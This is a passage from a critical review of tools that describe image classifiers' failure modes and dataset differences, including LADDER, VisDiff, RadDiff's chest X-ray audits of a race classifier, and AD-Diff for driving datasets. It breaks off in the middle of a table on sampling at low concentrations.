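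For waterbirds, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that match the keyword. But they also used CLIP to determine which images match, so the correlation could be strong even if CLIP was wrong about what the images show. The keywords also agree with the datasets' own labels for gender and background, which is a better check.

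### LADDER

In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) use a language model to form hypotheses about a classifier's errors. For each class, their program converts the classifier's internal vectors to the vector space of a CLIP-style model, then averages them separately for the images it got right and those it got wrong. It subtracts the average for the wrong ones from the average for the right ones and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the result. The sentences come from captions or, for X-rays, from radiology reports. GPT-4o uses them to propose features that the classifier may depend on, and writes several test sentences for each feature. The program then compares the classifier's accuracy on images that match the test sentences with its accuracy on images that don't.

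One experiment used a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by draining air through a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. LADDER reported an accuracy of about 98% for patients with a tube and 31% for patients without. A classifier that depends on the tube would tend to miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

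The size of that gap is doubtful, however. In a later experiment in the same paper, the original classifier is 60.3% accurate on pneumothorax patients without tubes. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but LADDER's way of testing hypotheses may exaggerate gaps. It uses the classifier's internal vectors to detect tubes, and those vectors also determine the classifier's answer. The hypotheses come from the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, so images that score low on "chest tube" will often be errors whether or not they show a tube.

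LADDER can also form hypotheses from metadata, which avoids this problem. For a classifier of breast cancer in mammograms, accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. That figure uses the recorded ages, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of who looks old.

### Why a correlate may not be a cause

All these methods find features that correlate with errors. A feature can correlate with errors without making images harder to classify, for instance if it is more common in difficult classes. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of musical instruments, 80 of them with people, and 100 of birds, ten of them with people. The classifier gets 60% of the instruments and 90% of the birds right, whether or not people appear. Its accuracy is then 63% on photographs with people and 85% on those without. This 21-point gap comes entirely from the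 mix of classes, and comparing photographs within each class would show no gap. Dunlap and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their DETR test by choosing classes with similar numbers of photographs with and without people.

A feature can also occur alongside something else that makes photographs hard to classify. ImageNet photographs with people in them often include other objects, such as clothes, bags and furniture, and classifiers do worse when several objects could be the right answer. These other objects may explain part of the gap of about three points for people.

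Some errors come from the labels. Kim and colleagues found the keyword "bee" among errors on ImageNet's class "fly", and the photographs did show bees. They also found "desk" among errors on "computer mouse", where the photographs also showed a desktop computer. Collecting more pictures of bees or desks would not fix either problem.

The ranker can also introduce errors, because CLIP may have trouble with the same images as the classifier. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, noticed a related bias when they used CLIP to retrieve photographs of an object. A ResNet-18 network detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The detection rate was also 8 to 15 percentage points higher in the closest photographs for airplanes, trains and giraffes, but it was lower for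 skis. The researchers suggest that CLIP favours clear, unobstructed views.

If so, CLIP will tend to give low scores to descriptions of an object that is small or partly hidden, and a classifier is also likely to miss such an object. In a set of errors, descriptions of the surroundings could then rank higher because descriptions of the object rank lower. "Objects or people in a marketplace setting" might rank highly for this reason, even if marketplaces don't confuse ResNet. Counting marketplaces by hand in both sets would show whether they are more common among the errors.

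### Testing descriptions on new images

The most direct test of a description is to collect new images that match it and measure the classifier's error rate on them. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) took 30 descriptions from each of two versions of Domino, covering six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. They found that 62% of the descriptions from one version and 33% from the other made no sense or didn't mention the right object ("a photo of skiing at sandal"). For each of the rest, they checked 50 matching images from the web.

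ViT-H/14, a strong classifier, failed on 8.6% of the images for one version and 7.3% for the other. Gao and colleagues call this close to the baseline, which is true if the baseline is the 11.5% failure rate on ImageNet. But ImageNet's scoring rule counts an answer as wrong if it names a different object in the picture, while the new test accepted any object present. Under the new test's rule, ViT-H/14 failed on only 1.3% of ordinary web images of the six objects. Domino's usable descriptions therefore pointed to harder images, though the classifier still got more than nine out of ten right.

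One description was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". It may have described the errors in its cluster well, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. An engineer who collected more pictures of seated women with brooms would mostly get images that the model already classifies correctly.

New images don't show which feature causes the errors, since photographs of seated women with brooms may also share a dim room or a partly hidden broom. To help with this, one could match each photograph that has the feature with one that lacks it but shows the same kind of object at a similar size, with a similar number of other objects. Any remaining difference in error rate can't come from the matched properties, though it could still come from one that nobody measured.

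### Editing images

Changing a feature in an otherwise identical picture is a stronger test of whether a classifier relies on it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, a program that automates this test. A language model forms a hypothesis about what a classifier relies on and generates or edits images to test it. It then generates one group of images with the suspected feature and one without, and starts again if the classifier's scores for the two groups are too similar.

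The tests of SAIA used 130 classifiers with built-in dependencies, such as a bus detector that gives its full score only to red buses. SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of a similar program that never rechecked its conclusions. SAIA had more trouble when a classifier depended on two features. It found both in four of five cases where the classifier needed them together, but in only one of five where either was enough. In an audit, a program that stops at the first confirmed cause can miss a second one.

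Applied to real models, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and that the detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding is more worrying because a detector shouldn't need a crosswalk to recognize a pedestrian, whereas a classroom may be the only sign in a picture that someone is a teacher.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that even a small edit can bring unrelated changes, because image generators fill in whatever usually accompanies a feature in their training data. Removing a crosswalk, for example, might also change the traffic or the width of the road. A person should therefore compare the pictures before and after the edit, and a control edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture would show whether editing alone lowers the score.

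A program can also search for a change to an image that alters the classifier's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with a classifier of smiling faces. The program changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark more visible, without changing the mouth. This suggests that the classifier had learned to use the watermark. Someone reading only descriptions of smiling and unsmiling people would probably miss this.

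### Retraining the classifier

If a feature causes errors, training on more images with that feature should reduce those errors. Gao and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 images from 30 groups in which people had found failures. The model's accuracy on new images from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

The researchers also trained a copy on 600 ordinary web images of the same objects, and its accuracy on the difficult groups rose to 82.5%. More than half of the 18.6-point improvement could therefore have come from extra training on any such images, and only the remaining 8.7 points are evidence that the groups themselves mattered. Without this control, the descriptions would have looked about twice as useful.

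Kim and colleagues used their keywords to divide the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier with a method that focuses on whichever group has the largest error. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with groups defined by the datasets' own labels.

| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Best method that infers groups without keywords | 88.8% | 88.5% |
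| Groups from Bias-to-Text's keywords | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Groups from the datasets' own labels | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The keywords worked about as well as the datasets' labels, so they evidently divided the images in a useful way. But a method that produces no words came within about two points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having a good description. Retraining also lowered average accuracy, from 94.9% to 93.2% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 92.1% on Waterbirds.

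Ghosh and colleagues retrained their pneumothorax classifier's final layer with LADDER's hypotheses, which raised its accuracy on patients without chest tubes from 60.3% to 76.2%. This is evidence that relying on the tube caused some of the classifier's errors, but patients without tubes may also have smaller lung collapses that are harder to see. Digitally removing the tube from an X-ray while leaving the collapse unchanged would isolate the tube's effect.

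### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Most of these tools depend on a person to look at a group of errors and work out what is wrong. Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can do this, using 15 computer science students with some experience in machine learning. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to detect objects in everyday photographs, then assembled 60 groups of images showing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Twenty groups came from Domino, 20 from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of errors.

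Each student saw the top 20 images from 12 groups, with the errors marked, and wrote down what kind of picture the network seemed to fail on. Three students judged each group, which gave 180 hypotheses. The students did not see Domino's own phrases.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find other photographs that might fit it, and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They counted it as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the object. They also used CLIP to choose the typical photographs, because it tends to retrieve easy ones. They found enough photographs to judge 136 of the hypotheses.

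| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis (average, out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong by this standard. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant. A hypothesis could fail the test and still be partly right, since a real gap of 15 points would count as incorrect.

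The students' hypotheses were no more reliable when they fitted more of the images, so a group that seems to have one obvious theme is no safer to act on than a mixed one. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was only 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods deliberately select errors. Suppose a network misses the broccoli in 30 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza, and in 30% of all photographs of broccoli. A clustering method could return 20 of the pizza photographs, 16 of them errors. Anyone who sees only those 20 will conclude that pizza causes the errors, although the network misses broccoli no more often on pizza than it does overall. VisDiff is less prone to this mistake because its ranker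 compares all the errors with all the correct answers. If the ranker's judgments were accurate, "broccoli on pizza" would be equally common in both sets and have an AUROC of 0.5.

The students also often disagreed with each other. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. An auditor working alone may not notice that the images support other explanations. Several people writing hypotheses independently would produce more candidates to test.

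Interactive tools let people test their ideas as they go. Gao and colleagues gave 40 participants AdaVision, which retrieves new images for any description and suggests other descriptions to try. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that had no suggestions. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of new images that matched AdaVision's descriptions, more than three times the rate for Domino's descriptions. *VISLIX* (2025) similarly lets people explore an object detector's errors through questions in ordinary language.

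Some later methods also address the problem of unrepresentative groups. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites Johnson and colleagues' finding and presents a program that tries to collect every example that fits a hypothesis, including those the model gets right. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for object detection and segmentation, tests whether errors become more common as objects fit a hypothesis more closely. For example, if detection gets steadily worse as more of a bicycle is hidden behind a car, that is better evidence than a few hidden bicycles that the detector missed.

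Evaluations have changed less. *HiBug2* (2025) had four practitioners rate its error groups for coherence, coverage and usefulness, but reports no test of whether the practitioners reached correct conclusions. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how purely each group it finds matches a single known failure, and favours small, uniform groups, such as young blond men within the larger group of blond men. Such a group can score highly even if the classifier does no worse on young blond men than on older ones.

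## Chest X-rays: RadDiff

VisDiff works poorly on medical images, as Dunlap and colleagues had warned. When Shen and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, it scored 1.75%, while their own program, RadDiff, scored 47.37%. RadDiff uses a captioner and a ranker trained on X-rays, and it proposes differences over several rounds. The researchers then applied it to questions without a known answer, including how a classifier can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

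### How the benchmark was made

The RadDiffBench benchmark uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Bisht and colleagues also tested CCDiff on this collection. Each X-ray comes with a radiologist's written report. GPT-4o generated 150 pairs of conditions from a sample of the reports, such as fluid around the right lung versus no fluid. Radiologists kept 57 pairs and rated 23 as easy, 21 as medium and 13 as hard.

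No existing classifier can reliably detect arbitrary findings in X-rays, so Shen and colleagues sorted the images by their reports. A keyword search retrieved reports for each pair of sets, and GPT-4o-mini assigned each report to set A, set B or neither. Radiologists who checked this step found it almost perfectly accurate. The pairs average 614 images.

Reports can contain information that the image lacks, because radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one. Two of the 13 hard pairs depend on whether an abnormality has worsened since the previous X-ray. RadDiff doesn't receive that earlier X-ray, so it can only guess from how severe the abnormality looks.

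GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, grades the descriptions on the same scale as in VisDiffBench. Its instructions are lenient. In one example, A shows an opacity (a pale area) in the left lung and B shows one in the right. The description "unilateral lung opacity" earns half a mark, although it is equally true of both sets.

### What each addition contributed

Shen and colleagues added their changes to VisDiff one at a time. Each of the 57 pairs is worth 1.75 percentage points, so the table also gives scores out of 57. Acc@N is the score of the best candidate anywhere in the list.

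| Version | Acc@1 | Marks out of 57 | Acc@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 1.75% | 1 | 28.95% |
| Captions from CheXagent | 9.65% | 5.5 | 78.07% |
| Ranking by CheXzero | 28.95% | 16.5 | 78.07% |
| Prompts written for radiology | 29.82% | 17 | 84.21% |
| Images as well as captions | 33.33% | 19 | 86.84% |
| Repeated rounds, returning the top 5 candidates | 43.86% | 25 | 89.47% |
| Repeated rounds, returning the top 10 candidates | 45.61% | 26 | 85.96% |
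| Zooming in on regions (the full RadDiff) | 47.37% | 27 | 90.35% |

VisDiff's single mark could be one full match or two half matches. Its Acc@N was 28.95%, so a perfect ranker would have scored 16.5 marks from the same candidates. Both the proposer and the ranker were therefore failing.

CheXagent, the new captioner, mostly fixed the proposer. Its developers trained a language model on clinical text and an image encoder on images paired with text, then trained the two together on examples of 35 tasks built from 32 public datasets (*A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation*, 2024). With CheXagent's captions, Acc@N rose to 78%, but the general CLIP model still ranked most of the right answers too low.

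CheXzero is a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays and their reports. It tripled Acc@1 without changing Acc@N, as expected from better ranking of the same candidates. But CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, the source of the benchmark (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*), so it may have already learned to match many of these images with the reports that define the sets. Testing RadDiff on another hospital's X-rays would show how much of the 19-point gain depends on this overlap.

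The ranker is still the weaker stage. RadDiff's candidates include answers that would score 51.5 marks, but its top choices score only 27. Shen and colleagues also replaced CheXagent's captions with the radiologists' own reports, which raised Acc@1 to just 50.88%. They take this as evidence that the generated captions are nearly good enough. However, Acc@5 on the hard pairs was 65% with the real reports and 31% with the full RadDiff. Better text evidently helps the proposer find the answer, but the ranker, CheXzero, often doesn't place it first.

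### Repeated rounds and zooming

After the first round, RadDiff's proposer revises the best candidates from the previous round. In one example, set A shows hearts of normal size and set B shows enlarged hearts. The first round's top candidates mentioned normal blood vessels in the lungs (0.846), normal bones (0.844) and normal heart size (0.830). People with normal hearts are often healthier in other ways, so all three descriptions separate the sets. By the last round, normal heart size had moved to the front of the description.

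That description also contains the phrase "in Group A", the kind of wording VisDiff's prompt forbids. RadDiff also returned one description of what is more frequent "in Group B" when it was supposed to describe Group A.

RadDiff zooms in between rounds. For each of the five best candidates, the proposer chooses a rectangle that should show the difference, given as four numbers between 0 and 1. RadDiff crops the X-rays to that rectangle and arranges the crops in a grid, with A above B, for the next round. This is practical because chest X-rays have a standard layout, with the lower right lung in roughly the same place. A rectangle half as wide and half as high as the X-ray gives that part of the lung four times as much area in the grid. When the right answer was fluid around the right lung, the rectangles gradually closed in on the lower right lung.

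Repeating the rounds added six or seven marks, but the score with zooming was only one mark higher than with ten returned candidates and no zooming, and two higher than with five. On the hard pairs, Acc@5 was lower with zooming (4 marks out of 13) than with five returned candidates and no zooming (7 marks). Shen and colleagues say every addition contributes substantially. The table supports this for the captioner, the ranker and the repeated rounds, but the radiology prompts added half a mark and the images two.

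RadDiff also still makes serious mistakes. In one easy pair, set A shows feeding tubes misplaced in the airway, and set B shows them correctly placed in the stomach. RadDiff's published example of a difference for this pair is instead about breathing tubes in a normal position, above the carina (the point where the windpipe divides).

### No pairs held out

Shen and colleagues don't mention holding out any pairs while developing RadDiff. They chose the number of rounds based on results on the same 57 pairs, using the second round when they returned ten candidates and the third when they returned five. This probably makes the 47% slightly too high. It can't explain the rise from one mark to 27, but it could easily explain a gain of one or two marks.

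The 23% score on the hard pairs is three marks out of 13. If these were three full successes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 54%.

GPT-4.1-nano also grades the differences it proposes, so it may favour its own wording. The researchers cite earlier studies in which language models and people gave similar grades, but those studies didn't involve X-rays. Radiologists could check for this bias by grading a sample of the descriptions. A stronger model might propose better candidates, so the 47% isn't a limit on the method.

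### Pneumonia survival and age in COVID-19

Shen and colleagues used RadDiff to compare pneumonia patients who died in hospital with those who survived or died at least a year later. They took equal numbers of both from each age and gender group. The patients who died in hospital had more tubes and catheters, more extensive opacities and more fluid around the lungs.

These differences are plausible, but tubes and catheters mostly show that doctors already considered a patient seriously ill. Matching on age and gender doesn't remove differences in severity or treatment. A researcher looking for early signs of high risk could compare only each patient's first X-ray after admission, taken before most of the treatment.

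RadDiff also compared COVID-19 patients over 60 with patients aged 40 or under, matched by gender. It associated the older group with overexpanded lungs and emphysema-like signs, and the younger group with widespread acute opacities. Both lists of findings also include pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), so they separate the groups less cleanly than the researchers' summary suggests.

Older people without COVID-19 also tend to have more chronic lung disease. The same comparison in patients without the infection would show which differences come from age alone. Only a difference that is larger among COVID-19 patients would suggest that age changes how the infection looks.

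Radiologists confirmed that the findings in these applications, including the race comparison below, were meaningful and clinically consistent. Their confirmation shows that the findings are plausible, but it doesn't show how often each feature appears in the two image sets.

### A classifier that predicts race

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports that neural networks can predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Radiologists generally can't, and the three whom Yang and colleagues tested did only slightly better than guessing. If an X-ray classifier can detect race, it might use race as a shortcut when diagnosing disease, so auditors want to know what it relies on.

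Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. It reached about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. They then selected the X-rays it classified as coming from White or Asian patients with more than 95% confidence and used RadDiff to compare the two sets in both directions.

For the White set, the descriptions included implanted ports for giving drugs, breathing tubes, large hiatal hernias (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and overexpanded lungs. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian set emphasized normal findings, such as "well-expanded lungs", compared with none of the top ten for the White set. When White and Black patients were compared, the descriptions similarly listed more abnormalities for White patients.

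Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies mainly on how hospitals take X-rays and treat patients, not on anatomy. They connect the normal findings with research by William Lotter, who found that the way hospitals take X-rays affects predictions of race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each type of X-ray view.

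The list of differences doesn't establish this conclusion. Hiatal hernias and overexpanded lungs are features of the patient's body, not of the procedure. If these X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, like those in the other experiments, a single hospital took them all, so differences between institutions are an unlikely cause.

RadDiff could also miss anatomical cues because its captions resemble radiology reports. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes another audit of a race classifier, where experts examined generated changes to X-rays. The classifier's estimated probability that a patient was Black rose as the bones became more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower relative to the lungs. Collarbone position could partly reflect posture rather than anatomy, but routine reports are unlikely to mention either feature often.

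In the same paper, 75.9% of X-rays of White patients and 72.1% of those of Asian patients were taken from front to back, as is usual at the bedside. If the shares were similar in Shen and colleagues' data, a perfect detector of this view would have an AUROC of only 0.519, so view alone couldn't explain the classifier's accuracy. Exposure, positioning and image processing might still contribute.

### Whether the models see some groups as healthier

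Another possibility is that RadDiff's own models report fewer abnormalities for some groups. The ranker could do this even if the captions were accurate. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and found no significant racial differences in AUROC for detecting a disease. But the false alarm rates of 107 models differed significantly between racial groups, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease. The models ranked patients about equally well within each group, but tended to give some groups higher scores.

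RadDiff's ranker compares scores between groups, so a shift like this affects its results. Suppose nobody in either group has a collapsed lung, but a model's false-alarm rate is 20% for one group and 32% for the other. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, "collapsed lung" would have an AUROC of about 0.60. RadDiff could then report a difference in disease where none exists.

The 117 models did not include CheXzero or CheXagent, but Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero directly on MIMIC-CXR. It wrongly classified Black patients, women and patients aged 18–40 as healthy more often than other patients. This fits RadDiff's comparison of White and Black patients, but doesn't show that CheXzero makes the same mistake with Asian patients.

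The evidence about CheXagent is more mixed. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of several models' reports on MIMIC-CXR across patient groups. CheXagent's scores on a measure of clinically significant errors varied about as much across racial groups as across age groups. However, several of the models did worse for White patients, and a less accurate report doesn't necessarily contain fewer findings. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025) found that scores also depend on the length of the radiologist's report and how many diseases it mentions. A captioner that treated every group alike could therefore still score differently on groups with different illnesses.

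In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025) used image vectors from three models to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal. CheXagent had the smallest average gaps between groups, about seven percentage points for each type of error. The largest gaps were between age groups. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant difference between White and non-White patients for its own report generator, though a small difference could have gone undetected.

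Age is a third possible explanation. Bhosale and colleagues note that the age distribution in MIMIC-CXR varies by race, and Shen and colleagues describe no matching on age for this comparison. If the White patients were older, they would be expected to have more hiatal hernias and overexpanded lungs. The Asian patients would then really have had more normal X-rays, without any error by the models. RadDiff also reported overexpanded lungs for older patients in the COVID-19 comparison.

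Shen and colleagues also write that their race classifier "underdiagnoses" Asian patients, but the classifier predicts race, not disease. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. Showing underdiagnosis would require a model that diagnoses disease and evidence that the patients it called healthy were ill.

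The differences may not concern the classifier, since they might also appear between random X-rays of White and Asian patients. A better test would use only White patients and compare those the classifier confidently labeled White with those it labeled Asian. Recorded race would be the same in both sets, so the differences would be more likely to reflect what the classifier uses. They would still be correlations, but one could test whether the ports and tubes affect the prediction by digitally removing them and seeing whether the predicted race changes.

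### "3.5 cm above the carina"

One description of the White set mentions breathing tubes "frequently 3.5 cm above the carina". CheXzero can't reliably verify such a measurement. Yang and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels for CheXzero, which is based on a version of CLIP that divides images into 32-by-32-pixel squares. If an X-ray covers an area 43 cm tall, each square covers about 6 cm, and 3.5 cm is only 18 pixels. The model might still represent positions within a square, but the resized image has no scale in centimetres.

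The description could have a high AUROC just because breathing tubes are more common in the White set. Radiologists often record the distance from tube to carina, so a captioner trained on their reports may include a typical number without measuring anything. One could test this by changing "3.5 cm" to "1 cm" or "7 cm" and ranking the description again. If the AUROC hardly changed, it would not be evidence for the distance. To verify the distance, a radiologist would have to measure it on the original images, which retain their full resolution and usually a physical scale.

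### An independent check

The radiologists' original reports would be a good first check on whether CheXagent created the difference. If they mention abnormalities less often for the Asian set than for the White set, and by about as much as CheXagent's captions do, CheXagent didn't create the difference. If the gap appears only in the captions, it probably did. The reports are imperfect evidence, however, because the radiologists who wrote them may have known the patient's race and medical history.

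A stronger check would have several radiologists examine a random sample from each set without knowing the patients' race or the classifier's prediction. They would mark each X-ray as normal or abnormal and record any ports, tubes and hernias. With 500 X-rays per set, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages would be at most about six points. Matching patients on age and type of view, which are usually in the metadata, would then show how much of the difference remains.

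## Driving datasets and rare differences

Street scenes lack the standard layout that lets RadDiff crop the same region from every chest X-ray. One picture may show a bus, four parked cars and a building site, and the next an empty road in the rain. Developers of self-driving cars need to know how driving datasets differ, because a car trained on one city's streets may perform badly in another. Truetsch and colleagues adapted VisDiff to driving data in 2026. They also measured how well it finds differences that appear in only a few images, which VisDiffBench doesn't test.

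### From street scenes to single objects

One of the datasets they used, nuImages, contains about 93,000 street images from Boston and Singapore. Dataset Ninja, a website with statistics on public datasets, reports that the makers labelled about 800,000 objects in these images, or between eight and nine per image. A proposer given 20 whole scenes from each set would have to compare more than 300 objects across images that also vary in weather, buildings and traffic.

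The objects are also small. The average adult in nuImages is 71 pixels high in an image 900 pixels high. The ranker in KIT-MRT's *AD-Diff*, the study's published code, takes images of 384 by 384 pixels and divides them into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. If a whole scene were shrunk to that size, the average adult would be about 30 pixels high, or two squares, and a work vest would be smaller than one square.

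Truetsch and colleagues therefore crop each object separately. File names in the code indicate that each crop includes a margin around the object and a red outline marking it, which helps when several people stand close together. The proposer can then compare pedestrians with pedestrians, and a user can trace a description back to the objects that fit it.

Cropping removes differences that belong to the whole scene, such as heavier traffic or narrower lanes. It also requires locating the objects first. nuImages comes with bounding boxes that people checked, but a detector would have to supply them for unlabelled data. If the detector missed pedestrians in dark clothing, they would be absent from both sets, so the comparison would not alert a safety engineer to people the car is also likely to miss.

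### AD-Diff Bench

To test the method, the researchers built AD-Diff Bench, a benchmark with three parts:

- **Web-scraped:** images from web searches, as in most of VisDiffBench, with easy, medium and hard pairs.
- **Annotation-filtered:** 60 pairs of sets, made of crops from driving datasets and sorted by the datasets' own labels. One pair contrasts "parked car" with "car stopped with driver inside".
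- **CLIP-filtered:** crops from driving datasets that the researchers selected with a CLIP-based similarity search.

The crops come from nuImages, the Waymo Open Dataset and KITTI, a German dataset from 2012. The annotation-filtered sets are the cleanest. The other two parts include some images that fit neither description, because search engines and CLIP make mistakes.

Results on the web-scraped part will be hard to reproduce exactly. German copyright law prevents the researchers from distributing the images, so they published only the web addresses. Some of those links will stop working, and KIT-MRT recommends collecting new images for the same descriptions.

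The open language model gpt-oss-120b grades the answers. Its agreement with a human annotator was 80.3% on VisDiffBench, but it might be less reliable on driving pairs, where a single word can distinguish a parked car from a stopped one. The same judge graded every method, so a consistent error would distort the absolute scores more than the comparisons between methods.

### Captions and images

All the proposers used Qwen3-VL-30B, an open vision-language model from 2025. The ranker was SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model. As in VisDiff, each proposer sampled 20 images per set in each of three rounds. The researchers also tried a single-stage variant, in which Qwen3-VL received 100 images from each set and both proposed and ranked the differences.

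The table gives Acc@1 and Acc@5 in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Web-scraped | Annotation-filtered | CLIP-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, image-based | 73 / 88 | 56 / 78 | 64 / 80 |
| Two-stage, caption-based | 70 / 83 | 60 / 83 | 63 / 81 |
| Two-stage, feature-based | 33 / 45 | 20 / 28 | 41 / 55 |
| Single-stage, image-based | 64 / 85 | 53 / 70 | 49 / 62 |

Captioning the images first no longer gives a clear advantage. The image-based proposer led the caption-based one in Acc@1 by three points on the web-scraped part and one point on the CLIP-filtered part, but trailed by four on the annotation-filtered part. A four-point difference on 60 pairs is equivalent to only 2.4 correct answers.

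Truetsch and colleagues credit recent progress in vision-language models, which now accept many images at once, so researchers no longer have to shrink 40 pictures into one grid. But the original advantage of captions may also have come partly from an uneven comparison. In tests by Dunlap and colleagues, GPT-4 with captions had a large lead over the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 with images, but not over GPT-4V. Truetsch and colleagues used one model for all their proposers, which makes their comparison fairer. Sending the images directly is also simpler and avoids writing 120 captions per comparison.

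The driving crops were harder than the web images for almost every method. The image-based proposer's Acc@1 was 56% on the annotation-filtered part, slightly below its 59% on the hard web-scraped pairs. It reached 75% on the medium web pairs and 84% on the easy ones. The crops have lower resolution and are often noisy, blurred by motion or poorly lit. Some of the differences are also hard for people to see. A tight crop may remove the best clue, such as the red traffic light that explains why a car has stopped.

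### One stage or two

The single-stage variant had more images to work with than the two-stage proposer, which can sample at most 60 from each set. Its Acc@1 was still lower than that of the two-stage, image-based method, by nine points on the web-scraped part, 15 on the CLIP-filtered part, and three on the annotation-filtered part.

Truetsch and colleagues attribute this pattern to noise. A ranker that scores every image can average out stray images, while a model that looks at one sample can't. The annotation-filtered sets have few stray images, so the ranker has less to correct.

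Filtering crops with CLIP may exaggerate the ranker's advantage on them. If the researchers selected crops that CLIP scored high for "delivery van", a similar model will probably also score them high for that phrase, even if some of them show minibuses. SigLIP 2 won't repeat all of CLIP's mistakes, but it could share many of them. The annotation-filtered crops avoid this problem, and the ranker helped least on those.

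The two methods differ in more than the ranker, because the two-stage version makes three requests and collects 30 candidates. Acc@5 gives some idea of how much each difference contributes. On the web-scraped part, the single-stage variant reached 85%, compared with 88% for two stages, so it usually found a good answer but often failed to put it first. On the CLIP-filtered part, the gap in Acc@5 was 18 points, so the single-stage variant's top five often didn't include the right answer. A cleaner test would have Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 rank the same list of candidates.

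The single-stage variant is still useful for a quick first look. It doesn't have to score every image, so it can be orders of magnitude faster on a large dataset.

### Concentration

The differences that matter for safety are often rare. Truetsch and colleagues give the example of a new fad for pink cars. The description "pink cars" would fit only a small share of the new images and almost none of the old ones.

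To imitate this, they added unrelated images from a third set to both the target set and the reference set. If a set starts with n images and the researchers add m others, its concentration is

c = n / (n + m)

Diluting a set of 50 images to a concentration of 0.001 requires adding 49,950 others, so the researchers used the 39 annotation-filtered pairs for which they had enough extra images. They chose extra images that resembled the originals to keep the task difficult.

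Dunlap and colleagues varied purity by swapping images between the sets, which weakens a difference in another way. Suppose every image in A originally shows a pink car and no other image does. The table compares the two procedures.

| Procedure | Pink cars in A | Pink cars in B | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% purity | 55% | 45% | 0.10 |
| Concentration of 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |

The difference score is the same in both rows, but the proposer's task differs. At 10% purity, it receives many pink cars from both sets and must detect a slight imbalance. At a concentration of 0.1, it receives about two pink cars among 20 images from A and none from B. The second case is closer to what an engineer looking for a new hazard would face.

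Accuracy stayed about the same down to a concentration of roughly 0.5, then fell fast. No method reliably described the difference at very low concentrations. Accuracy fell much faster for the single-stage variant than for the two-stage methods. This is stronger evidence for a separate ranker than the CLIP-filtered results provide, because human labels, not CLIP, defined these sets.

### What a sample of 60 images can miss

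Much of the failure at low concentrations follows from the number of images that the proposer receives. If a share c of the target images has some feature, the chance that at least one of 60 sampled images shows it is

1 − (1 − c)⁶⁰

One example may not be enough, however, because a single pink car among 20 is weak evidence that pink cars are a difference between the sets. The last column of the table therefore gives the chance that at least one of the three rounds includes two or more examples.

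| Share of target images with the feature | Average number among 60 | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more in one round |
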